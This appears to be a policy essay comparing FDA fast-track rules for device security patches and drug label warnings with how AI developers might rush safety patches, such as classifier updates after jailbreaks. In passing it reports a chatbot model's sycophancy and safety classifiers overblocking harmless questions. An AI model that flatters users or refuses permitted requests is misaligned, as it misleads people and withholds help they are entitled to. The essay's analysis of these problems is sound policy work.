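- it knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the flaw;
- within 30 days of learning about the flaw, it tells customers, identifies temporary protections and plans a fix;
- within 60 days, it tests and distributes a fix that makes the risk acceptable;
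- it belongs to an organisation through which companies share information about security threats, and gives that organisation its messages to customers.

A manufacturer that meets these conditions does not have to file a report, but it must still consider whether the change needs FDA review before release. The policy is therefore least strict about patches for minor flaws. For a dangerous flaw, the quickest response may be a temporary restriction. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer tells hospitals within 30 days to disconnect a device from their networks, then distributes a tested patch within 60 days.

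The manufacturer should also test routine patches to check that they fix the flaw without creating other risks, and should consider whether they significantly affect anything else the device does. A security patch that replaces the operating system, for example, might need FDA review. Anyone who cites this policy as a precedent for a fast track should mention these conditions, because the FDA dropped only its own prior review and left the manufacturer's testing in place.

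The manufacturer decides whether a risk is controlled, which gives it a reason to underestimate the danger. The FDA recommends a documented process that considers how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt. When there is no good data on the chance of an attack, one accepted approach is to assume an attack will happen. The FDA prefers a scoring system, which might make the manufacturer's judgment easier to check.

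Current guidance keeps this policy. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on February 3, supplements the 2016 document and refers manufacturers to its examples of controlled and uncontrolled risk. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the FDA issued the revision under a procedure for minor changes and clarifications. Both documents are recommendations, but the newer one also explains a binding law on devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Manufacturers applying to sell such devices must show that they will provide patches on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.

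The 2026 guidance also lists changes that may need FDA review before release, including changes to how a device checks identity or encrypts data. Security patches often make such changes, as Abbott's did.

### Applying this to chatbots

A protective update can be especially dangerous when it goes to everyone at once. Falcon could crash so many computers because customers had given it deep access to their machines and CrowdStrike could change its instructions on all of them within minutes. A chatbot's safety classifier has similar power because it can block any request, so a faulty one could stop the whole service. Even an urgent classifier update should therefore normally go to a small group of users for an hour or two first.

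The FDA's policy suggests sorting patches by the danger of the flaw, as Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks does, and requiring tests for new risks. Its temporary restrictions would also transfer well to language models, where developers could withdraw a feature while staff review the fix.

Letting each user decide whether to accept a patch works less well. A patient with a pacemaker bears both the risk of an attack and the risk of a failed update, so it makes sense for the patient to choose. With the housekeeping manual, a person who wants to make toxic gas would keep the flaw, and other people would suffer. Customer control makes more sense when the customer bears the risk of waiting, as when a patch stops outsiders from tricking a company's chatbot into revealing its files.

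A chatbot that runs on the developer's machines is usually much easier to restore. If Falcon had worked that way, restoring the old file would have ended the outage within a couple of hours. OpenAI needed about a day to roll back its sycophantic model, but users didn't have to repair anything. This advantage disappears if customers have downloaded the model, and a rollback can't undo harm from advice people have already followed.

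Noticing the defect may be much harder, though, because a missing warning about bleach and ammonia is easier to overlook than millions of crashed computers. Suppose 200 people a day ask a question that should produce this warning, and the developer first gives the patch to 1% of users for two hours. On average, that group would ask the question only 0.17 times (200 × 0.01 × 2/24), so the developer would probably see no sign of the problem. Asking the patched chatbot about bleach in 100 different ways before release would be a far better test and take only a few minutes.

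## The legal precedent: drug warnings that take effect before approval

Drug makers in the United States can add some safety warnings to their products before the FDA approves the wording. The company files a changes-being-effected supplement and can use the new wording as soon as the FDA receives the supplement. The practice dates from 1965, when, according to the FDA's later account in the Federal Register, the agency chose not to enforce its usual approval rule against certain changes that it wanted in place "at the earliest possible time". In 1985, the FDA stressed that this was a narrow exception.

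In this area of law, a drug's label is the whole document that tells doctors how to prescribe the drug, and it often runs to many pages.

### Four routes for a change

The FDA approves a brand-name drug based on a new drug application (NDA), which covers how the company makes the drug and what its label says. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, section 314.70 of the federal drug regulations, sets out four ways for a company to change either.

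| When the company can use the change | Manufacturing changes | Labelling changes |
|---|---|---|
| After the FDA approves it | Those with a substantial potential to harm the drug's quality, such as a new formula | Most changes |
| 30 days after the FDA receives the filing | Those with a moderate potential, such as some new equipment for making protein drugs | None listed |
| When the FDA receives the filing | Certain changes the FDA has singled out, such as added quality controls | New or stronger warnings, and a few others |
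| At once, with a note in the next annual report | Those with a minimal potential, such as a code stamped on a coated tablet | Editorial corrections |

The approval route for a manufacturing change depends mostly on how much harm the change could do. A company that wants to replace an ingredient with a safer one still has to wait for approval, because the new formula could cause harm even if the reason for it is good. Labelling changes follow a different rule, based mostly on whether the change makes the label more cautious.

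Even on the faster routes, a company must assess the effects of any manufacturing change before distributing the drug, and a changes-being-effected filing for such a change must include the studies and data. On the 30-day route, the FDA can stop the change during that period if information is missing or if the change should have gone through full approval. A company that needs full approval sooner can ask for expedited review on public health grounds.

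A company can also agree with the FDA on its tests in advance, as with the change control plans for medical devices. Once the FDA has approved a protocol for one type of manufacturing change, it may let the company use a faster route for changes of that type.

### Which labelling changes qualify

A company can use new wording on the FDA's receipt of the filing if the change reflects newly acquired information and does one of the following:

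- adds or strengthens a warning, a precaution, a listed side effect or a contraindication (a situation in which nobody should use the drug), if there is enough evidence that the drug causes the harm;
- adds or strengthens a statement about abuse, dependence, psychological effects or overdose;
- adds or strengthens a dosage instruction that is meant to make the drug safer to use;
- deletes a false, misleading or unsupported claim about what the drug treats or how well it works;
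- makes some other change that the FDA has specifically asked the company to file this way.

*Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes for Approved Drugs, Biologics, and Medical Devices* (2008) added the requirements about new information and evidence to the FDA's regulations. The FDA said it was only putting its existing practice in writing. Information is newly acquired if the company hasn't submitted it to the FDA before and it reveals a risk that is more serious, more frequent or of a different type than earlier submissions showed. It can come from a new trial, reports of side effects, or a new analysis of old data.

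Suppose the maker of a blood-pressure pill told the FDA years ago that 1 patient in 1,000 fainted. If the company pools its old trials and finds that the rate among people over 75 is 1 in 50, that analysis counts as new information, even though the FDA already has all of those trials. Information that a company has known about for years but never submitted also counts. Excluding it would only delay the warning, though including it may look generous to the company.

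The company needs "reasonable evidence of a causal association" to add a warning or precaution, and "some basis to believe" there is a causal link to list a side effect. Neither standard requires proof that the drug causes the harm. Several commenters on the 2008 rule still thought the requirement would delay warnings, because proving what causes a rare side effect can take a large trial. They proposed applying the evidence standard only to mandatory warnings and letting companies warn voluntarily on weaker evidence. The FDA refused because, in its view, the law sets both a minimum and a maximum for risk information, so a company can also break the law by adding an unsubstantiated warning.

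The company needs evidence that the drug may be dangerous, but it doesn't have to show that a new warning will make patients safer. The rule is based on the assumption that it will.

Newer labels open with a summary called Highlights, the most prominent part of the label. A company ordinarily needs prior approval to change it, even to add a serious new warning. The FDA has found this restriction unnecessary in practice and typically waives it when a company asks.

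Similar rules cover other medical products. eCFR's *Changes to an approved application* lists nearly the same labelling changes for biologics, such as vaccines and antibody drugs. The equivalent filing for medical devices that go through the FDA's fullest review is also called a Special PMA Supplement, and the 2008 rule applied the same two requirements to it.

### If the FDA disagrees

The FDA reviews the new wording and the supporting data while doctors are already reading the label. It can accept the change, reject it or ask for modifications. If it decides the change didn't qualify for the quick route, it treats the filing as an ordinary request for approval, and the company must stop distributing the drug with the new label. The company then puts the old label back on its website and, as soon as feasible, into the packages.

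This rollback is fairly easy because nobody has to recall or remake the pills. But doctors may remember a warning after it is removed from the label, and patients who stopped taking the drug may not start again.

Section 314.70 doesn't set a deadline for the FDA's decision on these filings. When someone asked the agency in 2008 to give a full written response to each one, it declined, saying the request lacked a compelling justification. A mistaken warning could therefore stay in use for a long time if the FDA was slow to review it. The biologics rules, however, let the FDA require a company that repeatedly breaks them to get approval before every change.

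### Why weaker warnings have to wait

Companies can add a warning quickly but ordinarily need approval before they remove or soften one. If the maker of the blood-pressure pill later finds that its figure of 1 in 50 came from a coding error, it can't use the same fast route to correct the warning unless the FDA specifically asks it to.

A company that sells a drug has a reason to play down the risks, so it makes sense to check changes that would help sales before they take effect. The same reasoning supports letting companies delete unsupported claims quickly, since a company rarely gains by claiming less for its drug.

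Stronger warnings can also do harm. In 2008, the FDA justified limiting the quick route by saying that excessive warnings may deter people from using a drug that would help them and may overshadow more important warnings. In a hypothetical example, a drug prevents 20 heart attacks a year among 1,000 patients and causes 2 cases of liver damage. If an exaggerated liver warning persuades 100 typical patients to stop taking the drug, it prevents 0.2 cases of liver damage a year but leads to 2 more heart attacks.

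The FDA's evidence standard makes such mistakes less common but doesn't rule them out. A company could have good evidence that its drug damages the liver and still describe the risk in a way that frightens patients who needn't worry.

### Lawsuits over missing warnings

A company that can add a warning without permission may be sued for not adding it. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) arose from an injury to Diana Levine, a professional musician who went to a clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, directly into her vein. Some of it entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm.

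Phenergan's label warned about gangrene and amputation if the drug got into an artery. It didn't specifically warn against injecting the drug directly, although using a saline drip almost eliminates the danger. A Vermont jury found the label inadequate and awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for an earlier settlement with the clinic.

Wyeth argued that it couldn't have obeyed both Vermont law, which required a better warning, and federal law, under which the FDA had approved the existing label. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning through a changes-being-effected filing, and there was no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected it. There was little sign of new information to justify such a filing, but the Court said Wyeth could have analysed the accumulating data itself (Gibson Dunn, 2009). The trial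 record included at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s.

The FDA's own review was slow. In 1987 the agency suggested different wording about the risk to arteries, and Wyeth submitted a label with that wording in 1988. The FDA didn't respond, and in 1996 it told Wyeth to keep the existing text.

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011). A generic drug must carry the same label as the brand-name drug it copies, and the FDA lets generic makers use the quick route only to match that label or to make a change the agency has requested. The Court held that a generic maker therefore couldn't have added a stronger warning by itself, so patients couldn't sue it under state law for failing to. As a result, a patient injured because of a missing warning can sue the maker of a brand-name drug but generally can't sue the maker of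 a generic with the same label.

The Court returned to brand-name drugs in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019, available on FindLaw). Merck's drug Fosamax strengthens bones by slowing their breakdown, which may also prevent tiny cracks from healing. More than 500 people who took it suffered an unusual fracture of the thigh bone. One was a 70-year-old woman who had taken Fosamax for about ten years. Her leg gave way as she turned to unlock her front door.

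In 2008, Merck asked the FDA to approve new text that listed these fractures as a side effect and discussed "stress fractures" in the precautions. The FDA accepted the side-effect listing but rejected the precaution, because stress fractures might not be clearly related to the fractures that doctors had been reporting. Merck could have revised the text and tried again, but it withdrew the application and used the quick route to add only the side effect. The FDA ordered a fuller warning in October 2010. When Merck again proposed the term "stress fracture", the agency explained that most practitioners took it to mean a minor fracture.

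Merck argued that the earlier rejection showed the FDA wouldn't have allowed an adequate warning. The Court held that a company making this defence must show that it fully informed the FDA of why the warning was needed, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve the warning. All nine justices agreed that a judge should decide the question instead of a jury. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Merck had met the test.

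Justice Alito, joined by two other justices, complained that the majority had left out much of what the FDA was doing. The agency had been studying the fractures for years, and in a safety announcement after the 2009 rejection it said the data hadn't shown a clear connection with drugs like Fosamax. Alito thought a decision by the FDA not to require a warning might show that the agency considered the warning unjustified.

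The Fosamax case supports both sides of the argument about speed. Review stopped a warning that the FDA thought would have made a serious fracture sound minor. But the full warning didn't appear until January 2011, and people kept taking the drug without it until then.

After these decisions, a brand-name company that is unsure about a risk has good reason to file a warning promptly and give the FDA all its data. The company has a defence if the FDA rejects the warning, and patients have the warning if the FDA accepts it. The same pressure could lead companies to warn about too much, which the FDA's evidence standard is meant to prevent.

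### The proposal for generic drugs

In November 2013, the FDA proposed letting generic makers use the quick route on the same terms as brand-name companies. Generics then made up about 80% of the drugs that pharmacies dispensed. The agency had also found that the median safety change to a label in 2010 came 11 years after the drug was first approved. By that time there may be several generic versions, and the brand-name company may have stopped selling the original.

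A generic maker that added a warning would have had to send its evidence to the brand-name company at the same time. The FDA would have posted each pending change on a public web page. After the FDA approved wording for the brand-name drug, every generic maker would have had 30 days to file matching text, so any differences between labels would have been temporary.

The FDA estimated the net cost at $4,237 to $25,852 a year, which is almost nothing for a national industry. But that estimate covered preparing and reviewing filings, and the critics were mostly worried about lawsuits. Letting generic makers add warnings could have removed the protection they had won in *Mensing*.

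FDA's *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule on Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes* (2018) records the other objections. Generic makers often lack the data to judge whether a drug caused a side effect. Doctors and pharmacists could face several versions of the safety information for the same drug. Supporters replied that patients would learn about dangers sooner, and that the threat of lawsuits would encourage companies to keep their labels current.

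The agency dropped the proposal in December 2018, citing "significant potential downsides" and the demands on its resources. DCAT's *FDA Withdraws Proposed Rule in Efforts to Modernize Generic Drug Labels* quotes a statement by FDA leaders Scott Gottlieb and Janet Woodcock, who said manufacturers had warned of "significant new burdens and liabilities". The two had also heard that the change might raise generic drug prices.

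Generic makers can still ask the FDA to approve a new warning in advance. But for older drugs, generic labels can stop being updated when the brand-name company leaves the market. RAPS, a society for specialists in medical regulation, reported an FDA estimate that brand-name companies had discontinued or withdrawn 1,170 of about 5,600 such drugs for reasons other than safety or effectiveness.

### When the FDA orders a warning

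Until 2007, the FDA could ask a company to add a warning but had no direct power to require one. Negotiations were often long. If they failed, the agency could warn the public itself, reprimand the company for a misleading label, or start proceedings to withdraw the drug. Withdrawal would have hurt patients who were benefiting from the drug.

Congress then gave the FDA the power to order changes to prescription drug labels when it learns of a serious new risk. FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2012) describes the steps:

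1. The FDA sends the company a letter with the evidence and its proposed wording.
2. The company has 30 days to file new wording or explain why it thinks no change is needed.
3. If they disagree, they have up to 30 more days to discuss it, unless the FDA grants an extension.
4. Within another 15 days, the FDA can order the change.

Even a company that resists can therefore expect an order within about 75 days. A company that accepts the FDA's exact wording can usually update its label much sooner. If the letter concerns only one product, the company can send a changes-being-effected filing and use the new label as soon as the FDA receives the filing. If the letter covers a class of drugs, the company normally waits 30 days in case another maker suggests better wording.

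The FDA can use this power on a generic drug only if nobody is selling the brand-name version, so it helps with some of the frozen labels. Brand-name companies must still update their own labels without waiting for a letter from the FDA.

### How well a safety patch fits the precedent

A new drug warning changes what doctors and patients know but leaves the drug unchanged, so a doctor who thinks the warning is exaggerated can still prescribe the drug. A safety patch changes the product itself. If a patched chatbot refuses to tell a parent which cleaning products are dangerous together, the parent can't override the refusal. The rule on warnings is therefore a good precedent for publishing a newly discovered flaw straight away, but a poor one for changing a chatbot's answers.

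The rule on manufacturing controls is a closer match. Under section 314.70(c)(6)(i), a company can tighten its specifications or controls as soon as the FDA receives the filing, if the change gives "increased assurance" that the drug has the quality and purity it should have. For example, the company might start testing every batch for one more contaminant. The drug's formula doesn't change, but the company doesn't ship any batch that fails the new test. Similarly, a safety classifier can block a model's unsafe answers without changing the model.

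| Safety patch | Nearest change to a drug | Usual route for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter classifier threshold | Tighter limit in a quality test | On receipt |
| Classifier retrained on a new jailbreak | Revised quality test | On receipt, if it gives more assurance than the old test |
| New line in the system prompt | Changed inactive ingredient | Prior approval |
| Refusal training | Changed formula or manufacturing process | Prior approval |
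| Looser classifier | Relaxed or deleted quality test | Prior approval, or 30 days in limited cases |

A stricter threshold fits the precedent best because it blocks everything the old one did and more. A retrained classifier would qualify only if it still stopped the older jailbreaks. A system prompt is text, like a label, but it behaves more like an inactive ingredient because it goes into every conversation. Refusal training is closer to a new formula, so drug law doesn't support rushing it.

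Even for classifiers, the analogy is imperfect because mistakes affect different people. If a new test wrongly rejects a good batch, the drug maker loses money, but the patient usually gets a pill from another batch. A classifier that wrongly blocks a harmless chemistry question leaves the user without an answer, while the developer loses very little. Drug makers also test purity against a specification that the FDA has approved, but nobody has approved a specification for which chemistry questions a chatbot should answer. A fast track for classifiers would need one, such as a cap on false positives.

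Copying the drug rules in full would make overblocking worse, because they make it faster to tighten controls than to loosen them. Anthropic took 59 days to loosen Fable 5's biology classifier, even though it didn't need a regulator's approval. Under drug-style rules, a developer would have had to do the same work and then wait for approval. Drug companies have a commercial reason to remove warnings too early, but a developer that has just suffered an embarrassing jailbreak may prefer to keep a filter that blocks too much. A fast track for safety patches should also let developers quickly loosen controls they have made too strict, at least by returning to a threshold that has already passed review.

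The fast track could require developers to document the new jailbreak or other flaw before using it, just as the drug rules require companies to produce new information about a risk. This would make it harder to pass off an ordinary update as a safety patch. Developers would also need to supply test results for the patch, because documenting a flaw doesn't show that the patch fixes it.

The drug route also relies on the FDA's power to make a company return to its old label. In places such as California and New York, where no regulator approves changes to models, copying the route would in effect let developers act alone.

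If the law let developers release certain patches before review, it could also expose them to liability for failing to do so. Wyeth couldn't blame the FDA for an inadequate warning because it could have strengthened the warning itself. Developers would likewise find it harder to blame the review process for a known jailbreak they had left open. They might also block too many harmless questions, since someone injured by following a dangerous answer is much more likely to sue than someone who was refused a harmless one.

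## Outcome studies: what happened after drug warnings were strengthened

The fast route for drug warnings rests on the assumption that a stronger warning makes patients safer. The main studies of that assumption cover warnings that the FDA requested or ordered. They therefore measure the effects of stronger warnings, but can't show whether companies make more mistakes when they change a label before the FDA has approved the wording.

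### The antidepressant warning

In 2003 and 2004, the FDA issued several advisories that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In October 2004 it ordered a boxed warning, its most serious kind, for every antidepressant, and in 2007 it extended the warning to people under 25. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reports that the new text also included an unusual statement that depression itself is associated with a higher risk of suicide.

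The agency had good evidence about the drugs. In trials with young people, those who took an antidepressant were 1.95 times as likely to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour as those who took a placebo (plausible range 1.28 to 2.98). Most of these events were thoughts, and the trials were not designed to measure suicide risk. In a later analysis of 372 trials with 99,231 adults, the odds of a suicide attempt among those under 25 were 2.3 times as high on the drugs. The drugs made no net difference for people aged 25 to 64, and seemed to protect those aged 65 and over. *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Regulation, 2026), by Marc Stone, Andrew Mosholder and Tarek Hammad, summarises these results. Two of the three had worked on the adult analysis.

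The FDA issued the warning so that doctors would watch young patients more closely. Researchers had to study what doctors and patients did afterward to find out whether it achieved that or mostly scared people away from treatment.

### Prescriptions and poisonings after 2004

In *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) used the records of 11 US health plans to follow about 1.1 million adolescents, 1.4 million young adults and 5 million older adults from 2000 to 2010. For each quarter, they worked out how many people received an antidepressant, how many died by suicide, and how many were hospitalised after poisoning by a psychotropic drug (one that acts on the mind, usually a tranquilliser). They used the poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts.

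Their method, an interrupted time series, compares a population with its own past. The researchers fitted a trend to the 15 quarters before the warnings. They set aside the next five, when the advisories and the news coverage were arriving, and compared the following six years with the path the old trend would have taken. Leaving out the adjustments for seasons and for the similarity of neighbouring quarters, the model is roughly

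y = a + bt + W(c + ds + es²)

where

- y is the rate in a given quarter, such as the share of adolescents receiving an antidepressant;
- t is the number of quarters since the start of 2000;
- W is 0 before the warnings and 1 after them;
- s is the number of quarters since the warnings.

The first two terms continue the old trend. The part in brackets is the estimated effect. In it, c is a sudden jump, while d and e describe how the path bends afterwards.

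| Age group | Antidepressant use compared with the trend, late 2006 | Psychotropic poisonings compared with the trend (plausible range) | Extra poisonings per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% | +21.7% (4.9% to 38.5%) | 2 |
| 18–29 | −24.3% | +33.7% (26.9% to 40.4%) | 4 |
| 30–64 | −14.5% | +5.2% (−6.5% to 16.9%) | 0.5 |

The percentages compare actual use with projected use, so the 31% figure for adolescents doesn't mean that use fell by 31% from its 2003 level. It implies a projected rate of about 2,250 per 100,000 and an actual rate of about 1,550. Use had been climbing before the warnings, so part of the gap is projected growth that didn't occur. Still, the change in trend was abrupt and large, and other studies found it too.

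The evidence on poisonings is weaker. The increase was about 77 cases among 2.5 million young people. Antidepressant use fell by 34.6% among adolescent girls, more than for adolescents as a whole, yet their poisonings hardly changed (+1.7%, well within chance). Boys' poisonings roughly doubled. If untreated depression caused the increase, it's odd that girls' poisonings didn't clearly rise too. When the researchers counted poisonings by any drug, the increase shrank to 13.9% among adolescents and disappeared among young adults.

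Lu and colleagues found no change in suicides at any age, but they could easily have missed one because there were so few deaths. Before the warnings, the adolescent rate was 0.31 to 0.82 per 100,000 each quarter, or about three to nine deaths in a group of that size.

### Are poisonings a fair measure of suicide attempts?

The health plans recorded hospital codes for deliberate self-harm too inconsistently to use, so Lu and colleagues used psychotropic poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. Earlier research had found that about 80% of these poisonings were suicide attempts, but that they captured only 38% of all attempts.

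Many researchers didn't accept these poisonings as a substitute measure for suicide attempts. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, argued in Psychiatric News' *Are FDA Antidepressant Warnings Linked to Rise in Youth Suicides?* (2014) that most such poisonings aren't suicide attempts and that most attempts by young people don't involve these drugs. He also pointed to a substantial rise in accidental poisonings from stimulants. The BMJ's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014) describes seven critical letters the journal had received about the study. In one of them, *Antidepressants increase, rather than decrease, risk of suicidal behaviours in younger patients* (2014), Moore alleged four flaws, each serious enough to invalidate the study. Lu and colleagues defended their findings but agreed that studies like theirs can be interpreted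 in more than one way.

The projected rate for adolescents was about 9 poisonings per 100,000. If 80% of those were suicide attempts, about 2 per 100,000 were not, and that rate would have had to double to account for the whole increase. Among young adults, it would have had to grow more than two and a half times. Those are large increases for three years, so accidents probably don't explain the whole rise if the 80% figure is right. But a much smaller rise in accidents would be enough if Olfson is right that most of these poisonings were never attempts.

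### What a before-and-after study can't separate

An interrupted time series handles slow changes well because the projection includes them, but it can't separate the effects of two events that happened at about the same time. Lu and colleagues therefore treated the warnings and the news coverage as a single event, so their results don't show the effect of the boxed warning alone.

Something other than the warning could have reduced antidepressant prescribing. Stone and colleagues note that popular brands lost their patents in this period and that manufacturers cut spending on promotion by about 35% between 2004 and 2006. Prescribing fell in 2005 in every age group up to 54, which they think looks more like an effect of reduced marketing than a reaction to a warning about children. Antidepressant use also fell among the older adults Lu and colleagues had planned to use as a comparison group.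 The warning could have affected these adults too, or something else could have been affecting the whole market.

The projection is also a weak point because the late-2006 estimates extend a trend from 15 quarters of data another 13 quarters into the future, and nobody knows whether antidepressant use would have kept climbing for that long. The data also describe whole populations, so they can't show that the young people who took overdoses were the ones who had gone without treatment.

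### The 2024 review and the argument that followed

*Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 of the 34 studies it found on the warnings, selecting those with designs that reduce bias. According to The Hospitalist, the studies reported that doctor visits for depression fell by 20–40% and antidepressant use fell by 20–50%. Only one study checked whether doctors monitored patients more closely, which was the purpose of the warnings, and it found no evidence that they did. The review also reported marked increases in poisonings and suicide deaths.

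Lu and colleagues did not find an increase in deaths in 2014, but Psychiatric News' *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* (2020) reports on a later study that did. The agreement among the 11 studies is weaker evidence than it looks because they all examine the aftermath of the same warnings, so anything else that changed in those years could bias all their results in the same direction. The review isn't a fully independent check either, since Soumerai was senior author of the 2014 study and Lu is an author of the review.

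In 2026, the argument moved to the policy magazine Regulation. In *A Tragic Unintended Consequence*, Khan, Arora and Prasad blamed the boxed warning for a rise in youth suicide and wanted the FDA to move the information to an ordinary section of the label. Stone and colleagues' main objection to the article was about timing, which also matters for the review's claim about deaths. Between early 2005 and the end of 2007, youth prescribing fell by 20%, while suicide rates fell by 46% among girls aged 10–14, by 30% among girls aged 15–19, and by less among boys. The steep rise in suicide among girls began in 2013–2014, after prescribing had returned to its 2004 level.

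These declines are a serious problem for the claim that the warning quickly caused many deaths. They may look larger than they were, because Stone and colleagues use 2004 as the base year for their charts and adolescent suicides had risen that year. Even so, a decline is far from the predicted increase.

Khan and his co-authors conceded the dip in their reply, Regulation's *Barriers to Care Remain* (2026), and also that causation is hard to establish. They suggested that the effect was delayed because new labels can take months or years to reach patients. That doesn't fit well with the prescribing data. Prescribing fell almost at once, and if the harm came from lost treatment, it should have started then.

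Both sides also cite Europe as evidence. Labels there advise against giving antidepressants to under-18s but carry no boxed warning, and youth suicide has generally been stable or falling. Stone and colleagues take this to mean that a stricter warning didn't lead to more deaths, while Khan and colleagues conclude that a warning without a box leaves doctors free to use their judgment. Because the European evidence fits both positions, it does little to support either.

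Sources also disagree about how long the fall in treatment lasted. *Duty to Warn*, a defence of the warning, says that antidepressant use recovered within five years and that newly diagnosed young people became more likely to receive psychotherapy. Lu and colleagues found that adolescents' use in the health plans they studied was still below its 2004 level in 2010. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found only temporary changes in the Netherlands and the UK, where use of the main class of antidepressants doubled between 2000 and 2010.

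The warnings and the publicity around them probably cut treatment for several years. The evidence that they increased suicides is weak, and so is the evidence that they achieved what the FDA wanted. Khan and his co-authors propose removing the boxed warning and watching what happens, but that would produce another before-and-after comparison with the same difficulties.

### Two decades of warnings on hormone therapy

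In the 1990s, more than a quarter of American women took estrogen, alone or with progestin. Many hoped it would prevent heart disease and dementia as well as treat menopause symptoms. But the Women's Health Initiative, a trial with more than 26,000 women, linked two kinds of hormone pill to higher rates of stroke, blood clots and breast cancer. After the first results came out in 2002, prescriptions fell sharply, even among younger menopausal women, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). The FDA then put a boxed warning on all estrogen drugs.

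On November 10, 2025, the FDA announced that it would remove the boxed warning from more than 20 menopausal hormone therapies. It will remove the statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia, but estrogen-only products will keep the one about endometrial cancer, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapy for menopause*. At the FDA's request, 29 companies have submitted new labels, and it has approved the first six.

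Supporters say the box frightened women the drugs would have helped. JoAnn Manson, one of the trial's investigators, told reporters that it "scares everyone away". She thought people might pay more attention without it to how the findings vary with a woman's age and health. The FDA estimates that millions of women avoided hormone therapy out of fear, according to ABC News' *FDA removes 'black box' warning label on hormone replacement therapy for menopause* (2025). The agency gave that figure while defending its own decision, and much of the fear must have come from news coverage in 2002, before the box existed.

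The critics objected partly to the procedure. *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the FDA acted on the recommendation of an expert panel it had convened in July. Some doctors thought the process was flawed, as *The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025) reports. Some patients also still need a firm warning. Consultant360's *HHS, FDA Initiate Removal of Black Box Warning* quotes the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which says that people who have had breast cancer still shouldn't take hormones that act on the whole body.

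The boxed warning lasted for more than 20 years, but it may have been too broad for only part of that time, because the trial did find these harms and the dispute is about which women they apply to. Evidence about who is at risk builds up gradually, so there was never an obvious day to remove the warning. Unlike a label change prompted by a new danger, the removal of a warning that has slowly become too broad has no clear starting point and may have nobody pushing for it, so the warning can stay until an official decides to reopen the question.

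Removing a warning can also take much more than the "reasonable evidence" that a company needs to add one. In 2016, the FDA removed a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects from bupropion, an antidepressant that also helps people stop smoking, after a large trial found that serious psychiatric problems were no more common with the drug than with a placebo. Few companies would pay for a trial like that on an old drug with cheap generic versions.

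### Labels that list hundreds of side effects

Even a justified warning takes up some of the reader's attention. In 2006, the FDA issued guidelines meant to discourage "exhaustive lists" of side effects. Jon Duke and colleagues (2011) then counted the side effects on US drug labels, in a study that Psychiatric News described in *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload*. According to the medical blog Better Health, they found 588 labels with more than 150 side effects, including 84 with more than 300. The longest list had 525, which would take a doctor more than 17 minutes to read at two seconds per entry.

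The most widely used drugs had a median of 79 listed side effects, compared with 47 for the rest. Newer drugs had longer lists than older ones, so the accumulation of side effects on labels over time can't be the whole explanation. Duke and colleagues weren't surprised, because newer drugs go through more rigorous trials and closer monitoring after approval.

The study shows how hard it could be to find a serious new warning among hundreds of minor ones. But a long list isn't necessarily a bad one, and counting entries doesn't show that doctors overlook the important ones. Duke wanted the FDA to require regular reassessment of any listed side effect without a clear causal link to the drug. In a commentary on the study, two pharmacists at the UCSF School of Pharmacy called for labels to list warnings in order of priority.

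None of these studies counts how often the FDA later revised or rejected a warning that a company had already put into use through a changes-being-effected filing. That count would test the fast route much more directly, because it would show how often FDA reviewers catch a mistake. It would have to separate small edits from real errors. If the agency changed 10 of 100 warnings, nine of the changes might only reword a sentence, while the tenth might withdraw advice that had kept patients off a useful drug for a year.
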